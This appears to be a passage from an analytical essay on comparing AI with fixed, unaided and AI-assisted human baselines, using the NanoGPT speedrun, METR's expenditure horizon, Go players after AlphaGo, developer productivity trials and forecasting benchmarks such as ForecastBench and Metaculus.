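The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest on which METR tested its expenditure horizon, provides data on all three baselines. Competitors race to train a model with 124 million adjustable numbers to a fixed level of accuracy on eight high-end processors. In May 2024 this took about 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached about 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026, after 77 records from 36 contributors, it stood at 86 seconds.

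An AI system that cut the time to two minutes in March 2026 would have beaten every record up to early autumn 2025, but it would have been 40% slower than the record that stood in March. Whether it had "beaten the human record" would therefore depend on which month's record it was compared with.

Old records are also easier to match than they were to set. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gives an agent the program behind one record and asks it to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints. It describes reproduction as a "more modest goal" than new research. For each of its 19 tasks, people have already found the improvement and published how it works.

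A model may even have read the solution. METR started some agents from a five-minute record of November 2024, and one of them, a version of Claude, proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" from later records. METR did not use those runs as evidence. The same problem arises well outside this contest. A model trained in 2026 has learned from what people wrote up to then, so when researchers compare it with people in 2024, part of its lead comes from work that people did in 2025.

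The work behind the records also changed. In an earlier post, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 introduced an idea invented in the contest, compared with 33% of the later records. Nearly all the others in the first 20 applied or adapted published research. Someone who knew the literature well could have set many of the early records, but that knowledge is less and less sufficient for setting a new one.

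The current record also has not been purely human for some time. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which everyone else had missed. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but adds that recent records by people alone look much the same. The leaderboard records the best that people have done with whatever help they wanted, so it is close to a contemporary assisted baseline.

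The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes and lets competitors change little except the method that adjusts the model's numbers. *Prime Intellect's Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Two agents used about 10,000 training runs in total. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods, but they depended on new methods that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the starting point.

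Later in the year, the company tested 18 models without internet access. In *Prime Intellect's Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 steps, which was 264 fewer than the human record in May. But by then the human record was a claimed 2,600 steps, 126 fewer than Fable 5's result.

In the few months between the two tests, the human record improved by 390 steps and the best AI result by 204. In the notation above, b was larger than a, and the AI lost the lead it had held in the spring. The comparison is rough because the later test had a stricter standard of proof and the agents could not look up other people's methods. Prime Intellect had published the agents' notes and programs from May, so the human competitors could study everything the agents had done then. The human improvement may therefore be partly due to AI progress.

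Amazon has since announced a deal with the AI company Recursive. According to the announcement, Recursive's automated research system achieved new best results on three benchmarks, including the speedrun. The system reportedly beat both a two-year human record and a live effort by people and AI together. Beating the live effort would be more impressive, because those people could defer to their own AI. But this is a company's account of its own work, published to mark a commercial deal, so it deserves less weight than the detailed records from METR or Prime Intellect.

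### What an improvement costs

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and an AI agent would improve on the current record by the same amount. METR estimated that each 1% improvement by people costs $2,500. It based this figure on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the hours behind each record, which METR raised by 58% to match the contributors' own estimates.

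METR ran six models as agents, starting each from record 78 with 32 processors and about $10,000 to spend. It repeated the runs behind each claimed improvement at least 40 times to rule out luck. Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. After spending $3,300 it had gained about 1.3%, the same as people would have gained for that money, so $3,300 is its expenditure horizon. By the end it had gained about 1.5%, whereas people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

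The result depends heavily on the estimate for people, as METR's own calculations make clear.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the assumed human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold, although the model has done the same work. Neither figure accounts for quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". Both agents started from the March 2026 record and beat it, but fell short of the July record.

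These horizons are probably already too low for the best models. The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Prime Intellect's later test on the other track, those two closed 39% and 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while Fable 5 closed 82%.

The two curves cross only because agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do. If an agent stayed ahead of people at every budget, the curves would never cross and its horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if agents stayed ahead in this way throughout advanced AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

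METR also sketches a hypothetical third curve for people working with AI, which should lie above the other two if people use the AI well. The curve illustrates the deference argument, but nobody has measured it. METR would like to compare people with and without AI on such a problem, but thinks the experiment would be hard to organise. The Decoder thinks this gap may be the study's biggest limitation, since people working with AI now do most AI research.

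### What the surveys ask

Expert surveys have the same problem of definition, which affects their results. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether anybody would adopt the machines and to exclude tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

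AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The 69-year difference between the two answers must come largely from the wording, and it is far larger than most disagreements about doubling times.

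The phrase "unaided machines" means that no person helps the machine, but it leaves open whether the human workers have machines too. If they do, the deference argument applies, and AI alone can at best equal them in quality. It can still be cheaper, because a company that uses only AI pays no wages. Whether AI alone could ever satisfy the definition would then depend on how strictly one reads "better".

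The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a different definition when it surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. It asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave that a median chance of 80%. This implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.5 × 0.8), so the date at which the experts would consider it more likely than not is later.

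| | AI Impacts, 2023 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | Mainly non-physical occupations |
| Human baseline | "Human workers" | 90th-percentile professional |
| Condition on price | Cheaper than people | None in the definition above |
| Median date | 2047 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

The two 2047 figures therefore refer to different events. The institute's definition leaves out plumbing and surgery and sets no limit on cost, which should make it easier to satisfy, yet its experts gave a later date. The higher human standard might explain some of this, and the choice of respondents probably explains more. "The 90th-percentile professional" can also mean a professional of 2026 or one of 2047, who will have had two more decades to learn and will almost certainly use AI at work.

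Some questions specify which humans AI is compared with. AI Impacts asked when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothes shop, and when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. The race sets a contemporary baseline because the robot would compete against people running at the time. The AI Futures Project's definition of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" compares AI with contemporary humans working without AI, so the group's forecast of 2027 could come true while people who use AI still contribute a good deal to research.

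### Which baseline fits which question

A fixed past baseline is usually enough for judging whether AI can take over existing work. For example, a company can check whether AI processes invoices as well as its staff did in 2025. Dates extrapolated from METR's trend are most relevant to this kind of question. The exception is work whose standard rises with the competition. An advertising campaign that would have won customers in 2025 may fail in 2030 if every rival's campaign has improved.

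Competition for jobs depends on how much a person adds to AI's output and how much the person costs. Suppose AI alone would produce $500,000 worth of designs a year for a company, and a designer working with the same AI would produce $560,000 worth. The designer adds $60,000, so the company gains by hiring the designer at a salary of $50,000 but not at $80,000. People can therefore lose their jobs while they are still ahead on the assisted baseline, or keep them after AI has passed the unaided one. The unaided baseline matters more where people have to work without AI, for example during an outage, or when they check a system's work and can't rely on a similar system to do it.

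The only suitable baseline for judging whether AI advances knowledge is the current state of the art, regardless of who achieved it or what help they had. A system that reproduces the three-minute speedrun of January 2025 shows skill, but it doesn't let anyone train a model faster than before. Originality is harder to compare than speed. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was absent from the published literature. Of the experts' submissions, classified in the same way, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, 8% modified a known part, and none was an invention. METR estimated that in the speedrun, original ideas took people about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as borrowed ones. With 40 hours of computation and a good stock of published methods, borrowing was probably the sensible choice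 for both the models and the experts, so the test doesn't show which of them would invent more if they had a year.

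## How much people improve when machines do

The crossing dates in the last section depended on how fast people improve, and the examples assumed a rate. To measure it, researchers need a field with a long record of human work, a known date when machines overtook people, and a single standard for scoring old and new work. Few fields have all three, and the best is Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory.

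People may learn from AI and then do better even when they work alone, which raises the contemporary unaided baseline. Or they may do better only while using it, which raises the contemporary assisted baseline and can leave their unaided work unchanged or worse.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Stronger programs followed within a year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares professional Go play before and after these events, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021.

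They scored every move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. In each position KataGo picked its own move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player really made. The score is

quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move),

with both chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move would give the player a 52% chance and the player's own move gives 49%, the move scores 97. A game from 1955 and a game from 2020 go through the same program, so the scores are comparable across the whole period. Shin and colleagues used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found most of the learning from AI.

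The quality of players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose after superhuman programs arrived, by 0.60 points for most moves and 1.11 points for novel ones. A novel move is the first in a game to produce a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Such moves used to score 0.61 points worse than others, but afterwards scored only 0.09 points worse. Players also began to depart from recorded sequences earlier in their games.

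Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their play. This may be part of the explanation, but each game has only one novel move by this definition, so its extra half a point adds less than 0.01 to the average over 60 moves. Nearly all of the rise came from other moves. Novelty could still explain the rise if leaving the known sequences early also improved later moves, but the comparison can't show whether it did.

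Memorising the machine's openings can't explain the whole rise either. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved in much the same way. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any recorded game, so players have no known sequence to remember. The players seem to understand something about the game that they didn't before.

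Professional Go players learned from AI mostly by studying how programs evaluate positions. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the program Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. They found no significant improvement in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see AlphaGo's moves but not the alternatives it had considered. In October 2017, Leela Zero became freely available, and tools built on such programs let players see several candidate moves, each with its winning chance and likely continuation.

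South Korea's military service provided a control group. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and players who were in the army when the programs appeared had little chance to study with them. Compared with those players, players with access cut their average loss per move by 0.28 points over the first 50 moves, with a standard error of 0.09. Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had played no worse than the rest, so military service alone doesn't explain the difference.

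In both studies, players who trained with programs may have scored better when judged by a similar program only because they had learned to imitate its moves. But in the Korean games, the winners' moves were closer to the program's standard than the losers' were, with average losses of 3.43 points against 3.88. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the scores reflect playing strength.

Over whole games, the Korean professionals lost an average of 3.49 points per move relative to Leela Zero. Improvements of 0.28 and 0.60 points are 8% and 17% of that. The comparison is rough, because the improvements cover only the opening and the two studies used different programs. It may also overstate how much of the gap the players closed, since the Korean data show no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, and the program's lead is largest in the middle of the game.

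Small differences per move add up, however. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so 0.60 points per move comes to 18 points. By KataGo's estimates, a professional who had studied with AI would finish the opening with about a 68% chance of beating an otherwise equal player from before 2016. Even these much-improved professionals were no match for a program, against which someone who loses 3.49 points per move would use up the 50 points of an even position in about 14 moves.

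### What remains when the help is gone

People can also improve a lot by practicing a task new to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI were factually accurate. Individual raters working without AI got 75.1% of 1,918 sentences right. In a later wave of the experiment, raters from the same pool got 82.7% right, again without AI. The AI system built for the task scored 87.7%, so its lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0.

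Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice. But some raters had worked with an AI assistant between waves and may have learned from it, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Whatever the cause, a human baseline from the first wave was badly out of date by the last one.

The best-known evidence of a loss comes from a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes. During practice, 13 classes used a plain chatbot, 14 used a version set up as a tutor, and 17 had no AI. Minutes later, all the students took an exam on similar problems without AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data. The table shows how each AI group differed from the classes without AI, in normalised scores.

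| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +0.137 | −0.054 (−0.124 to +0.015) |
| Tutor version | +0.361 | −0.004 (−0.042 to +0.033) |

Bastani and colleagues reported the chatbot group's lower exam score as a real loss. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues are less sure, because students in one class share a teacher and much else, so 2,848 results from 44 classes carry far less information than 2,848 independent ones. Six of the 13 chatbot classes also had teachers with no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. With corrections for the small number of classes, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot did harm, though it may well have.

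The experiment is more informative about gains. The top of the interval for the tutor version's effect on exam scores was 0.033, less than a tenth of what it added during practice. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students could do alone a few minutes later. A same-day exam can't measure the effects of months of use.

Adults showed a similar pattern in Othello, a board game with 64 squares in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people finish a partly played game with an AI assistant and 100 people finish it without one. Those with the assistant averaged 27.3 discs and those without it averaged 21.5. Everybody then played two similar endings alone, and those who had had help finished with only 0.25 more discs than the others (interval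 −0.58 to 1.09).

Some people did seem to learn. Those who explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages to the assistant later held 1.78 more discs than people who had never had help. Those who often asked for the best move did better while they had the assistant and worse afterwards. Li and colleagues did not assign people to use the assistant in either way, so those who explained their thinking may have been more engaged. But their measured skill before the assistant became available did not explain the difference.

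People can also learn a machine's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a medical training experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which an AI system gave good advice on most cases but consistently bad advice on one kind. After the advice stopped, trainees who had received it misjudged 26% of cases of that kind, compared with 1% for trainees who had never received it. Those who had received the advice also made the same error on ambiguous cases they had not seen before. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite observational evidence that doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. But in another experiment they cite, practising with AI improved people's later unaided writing.

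Go professionals had a reason to learn that most of these people lacked: they had to play their matches without AI, against rivals who were studying with the same programs. The students and Othello players could use a machine to help finish their task. If this explains the difference, AI will raise the unaided baseline mainly in fields where people still have to perform without it, and there may be fewer of those fields as AI spreads.

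### Developers with AI and without it

The Go records include one accidental measurement of assisted play. A 13-year-old professional confessed to secretly using a program during an online tournament match in September 2020. Shin and colleagues found that she lost an average of 1.02 points per move in the first 50 moves of that match, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches. The difference of 1.33 points per move is nearly five times the 0.28 that Korean professionals gained by studying with programs. One match is very little data, but using a program during play could easily help several times as much as having studied with one.

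The benefit is harder to measure in ordinary work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises experiments with earlier AI tools. Programmers finished a task 56% faster in one experiment and produced 26% more in another set of experiments. Customer-support staff became about 14 to 15% more productive on average, and novices became 34% more productive. Gains like these help the average worker more than the expert, so they raise a baseline such as the 90th-percentile professional by less.

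METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, addressed some weaknesses of that research. The 56% figure comes from an exercise in writing a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming. Other experiments counted changes to the code, which developers can make more of without getting more done. For the METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

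The developers took 19% longer with AI (interval 2 to 39%). They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take them 71 minutes with it, and they would think it had taken 48.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

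The true speed-up is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, METR measures no saving.

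METR lists other problems with the trial. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept more people away. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long either job had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes, based partly on what developers told METR, that the newer tools probably speed developers up materially. The trial also shows how hard it will be to measure the contemporary unaided baseline in future, since some developers don't want to work without AI even when they are paid.

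Methods that take fewer resources have their own weaknesses. In another analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks. The estimates implied that AI made the staff members about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

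People do different things when they have AI. A researcher might spend an hour making an interactive chart that would have taken two days by hand, but AI has saved that time only if the researcher would have made the chart without it. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working.

### Teams of people and machines

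In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a chess match in León, Spain, each consulting a computer during the games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier, when neither used a computer. The computers removed most of his advantage, much as AI support tools later gave novices the largest gains.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs running three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that how a team worked with its computers mattered more than how well its members played, and that a good team could beat a strong program playing alone. At that time, people still had knowledge of chess that programs lacked.

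Programs have since improved so much that a person can add little. If a person's help raised a program's score against an identical program from 50% to 55%, that help would add 35 Elo points to the program's rating. The best programs have gained roughly 30 Elo points a year since 1997, so that help would equal little more than a year of progress. It has also become hard to tell whether people add anything. Top correspondence players, who may use programs and take days over a move, now draw nearly all their games, so the results no longer distinguish good teams from bad ones.

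Experiments often contradict the deference argument that people with AI should never do worse than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better partner would alone. The teams tended to do better when the person was the stronger partner, or when the AI did only part of the task. People will be the stronger partner less often as AI improves.

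The fact-checking experiment shows why deference fails. Jain and colleagues gave raters different amounts of information from the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Raters working alone were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it judged wrongly. When they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. They deferred to the AI more in both cases. Once raters had more practice, seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

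A simple rule decided better than the raters when to trust the AI. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They accepted its verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and gave the 280 doubtful ones, 14.6% of the total, to people who had not seen its answer. On those 280 the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the raters 71.3%. The formula for overrides from the last section gives the overall accuracy as

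87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 89.3%,

which is what Jain and colleagues measured. The combination beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, even though the raters were much less accurate than the AI overall.

The total rose to 91.3% when raters could see web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Practice may explain about half of that increase, because the same division of work reached 90.3% with unassisted raters in the last wave. By then, the AI's evidence no longer measurably improved raters' accuracy.

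Deferring to AI can also slow people down. The developers in METR's first trial had to write instructions for the AI, wait for its code and check it. On tasks they knew well, this may have taken longer than writing the code themselves.

### How fast people have gained

Go professionals improved by 0.60 points in about five years, or about 0.12 points per year. At that rate they would need 29 years to close a gap of 3.49 points, even if the program never improved. They probably couldn't sustain that rate, since most of their gains came in the opening and soon after the new tools appeared. Still, they improved far faster than at any time in the previous 66 years. A forecaster in 2015 who assumed from the record that human play had stopped improving would have been wrong within three years.

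The fact-checkers closed more of the gap with the AI, cutting their error rate from 24.9% to 17.3%, or by nearly a third. Another cut of the same proportion would bring it to 12.0%, slightly below the AI's 12.3%. But beginners tend to improve fastest at the start, and Jain and colleagues kept the AI fixed to study the people, while a company would have replaced it with a better model.

The developer trials allow a very rough estimate of how quickly people working with AI are improving. Tasks done with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks done without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, so assisted developers became about 1.45 times as fast. If the two trials were seven or eight months apart on average, their speed was doubling every 14 months. A horizon that doubles every 4 months against fixed human times would then double every 5.6 months against developers with AI,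 and would reach a working year in July 2029 instead of August 2028. The intervals are wide enough that the developers may not have gained any speed, but the missing tasks mean that they may have gained much more. Kwa's disputed estimate that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic suggests a pace of the same order of magnitude.

The NanoGPT speedrun is the only case so far in which people appear to have outpaced machines for a time. Those people could study the AI agents' published work and use AI themselves. No group working without AI has kept up with a machine that was still improving.

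## Forecasting contests with a frozen and a live human baseline

Forecasters estimate how likely events are, such as a war breaking out or a central bank cutting interest rates. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters who answered questions in July 2024, while the forecasting site Metaculus runs live contests in which people and AI answer the same questions at about the same time. By September 2026, AI had roughly matched the 2024 superforecasters and had won one of the live contests, but whether it forecasts better than the best people of 2026 was still in dispute.

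### Scoring a probability

In July 2026 Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that AI would win the site's summer tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI did win. The Brier score of that forecast, or its squared error, is

(0.15 − 1)² = 0.72.

If AI had lost, the score would have been 0.02. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.72 is far worse, but even a forecaster whose 15% is exactly right will get it about one time in seven, so only averages over many questions mean much.

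ForecastBench now converts the average Brier score into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, uses an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters score 70.6 and the best AI systems of early 2026 score 67.9. A score of 70.6 means the superforecasters did as well as someone who gives a probability of 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that doesn't, not that they got 70.6% of the questions right.

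### The superforecasters of July 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that issues new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. All concern the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistical series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given month than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether people will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally.

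For the human baseline, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions. Each had to answer 20 alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. On average, eight people answered each question, and their median forecast, used as the baseline, scored 0.096. The median of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

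This baseline is fixed in the past and effectively unaided by AI. Even if some superforecasters consulted a chatbot, it probably helped little, because the models of the time were no better at forecasting than the public.

### Comparing people and models on different questions

As of July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had not surveyed the superforecasters again. Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty.

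For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the calculation from the benchmark's published code and data. On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The result is 0.0596, or a Brier Index of 75.6.

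In April the superforecasters' forecasts were unchanged but had an index of 80.3, because the average difficulty of the pool had risen by more than a third. Index scores from different months are therefore not comparable, although scores published on the same day are.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. As with a capability index, models that answered questions in both periods let the institute compare the superforecasters with the newest systems, but each extra link in the comparison adds error.

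### Predicted and claimed dates of parity

In 2024, Karger and colleagues fitted a line relating the models' scores to their training compute, and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The upper end of the 95% interval is nearly 900 times the lower end. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the interval spans four and a half years.

Later estimates used dates instead. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model scored 0.101 after adjustment, against 0.081 for the superforecasters, and that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, the 0.020 gap would close in 15 months. Their fitted line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

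By March 2026 the projected date had slipped to March 2027. It moved to May 2027 when the institute switched to the Brier Index, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence for preferring either line. They also note that their intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting a line, and hold only if progress stays linear.

The Forecasting Research Institute claimed parity sooner, on 16 July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model turn them into a final answer. The p-value for its comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the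 two were equally accurate, chance would put the system at least this far behind 41% of the time.

The superforecasters were still narrowly first overall that month. Lightning Rod, which has its own model on the leaderboard, reports in its post *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* that they scored 69.3 and that its model was fourth with 67.7. On market questions, however, Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters, and in August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. Seventeen newer entries were also ahead of them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

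The July announcement came four to ten months before the dates in the earlier central estimates, but it concerns a weaker event than the one those estimates were for. A system that is slowly catching up with human forecasters becomes statistically indistinguishable from them some time before it equals them. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The same distinction matters for a survey the institute published in February 2026 on when AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. These dates now look late, though the July results did not yet show AI ahead overall. One respondent expected some system to beat the baseline by luck because the institute tests so many. If 20 slightly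 weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed.

### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. He argues that AI's superiority will remain a hypothesis until both sides answer the same questions at the same time.

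The institute had listed this among its caveats, and says its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Dominus notes that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a different mix of market questions could have made the superforecasters look better or worse. Correcting for the mix moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But that correction doesn't cover dataset questions, and it can't show how the same people would have done in 2026.

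One way around the problem is to test a new system on old questions. In one test, a system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. But a system that searches the web for a 2024 event may find articles published afterward. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses published in May, reports that 1.65% of the search results in that test had leaked later information. It concludes that no claim of parity up to then had ruled out leakage or chance.

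Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The objection about updating is fair, but the one about working alone is overstated, since they spent about half the experiment in a group. Good Judgment usually assigns 16 or more people to a question, twice as many as ForecastBench had on average. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that a single model had to compete with the median of a crowd. That complaint applies less to the leaders of 2026, several of which combine the forecasts of many models.

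The other main objection is that models can copy the market's forecast. Entrants see each market question with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, the leading model of October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues discovered this themselves and agreed that such scores are weak evidence of ability. They pointed to a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the prices. The institute has since told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

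Dominus calculated that, on the August scale, somebody who always copied the market price shown would score 70.9, and somebody who submitted the newer price on the due date would score 72.3. ForecastBench's own test models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their skill came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. But Cassi and the superforecasters scored well above both copying levels. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right", so copying can't explain why Cassi ranks above them.

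It is less certain that either of them beats the market. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once he corrected for running so many tests. When he tested Cassi and the superforecasters separately, both did better than the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers separate tests fair because others had named these two before his analysis. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it was already leading on much of the same data, so hindsight still biases its p-value downward.

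The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new types of question. Good Judgment replied that another single round would only update the human baseline temporarily, which is true unless the institute keeps running new rounds.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has been running live comparisons since 2024. It pays "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their record on the site, to answer some of the questions it gives to AI forecasting programs, or bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the contest of January to April 2026, in which ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of that period, so the news available to them was at least as recent as what the Pros had. Neither side could see the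 other's forecasts.

Metaculus used the bots' results on the other questions to pick the ten best, then combined their forecasts and did the same for the Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the Pros gave to it).

A score of zero means the bots and the Pros tied. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave 70%, the bots score −15.4.

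| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
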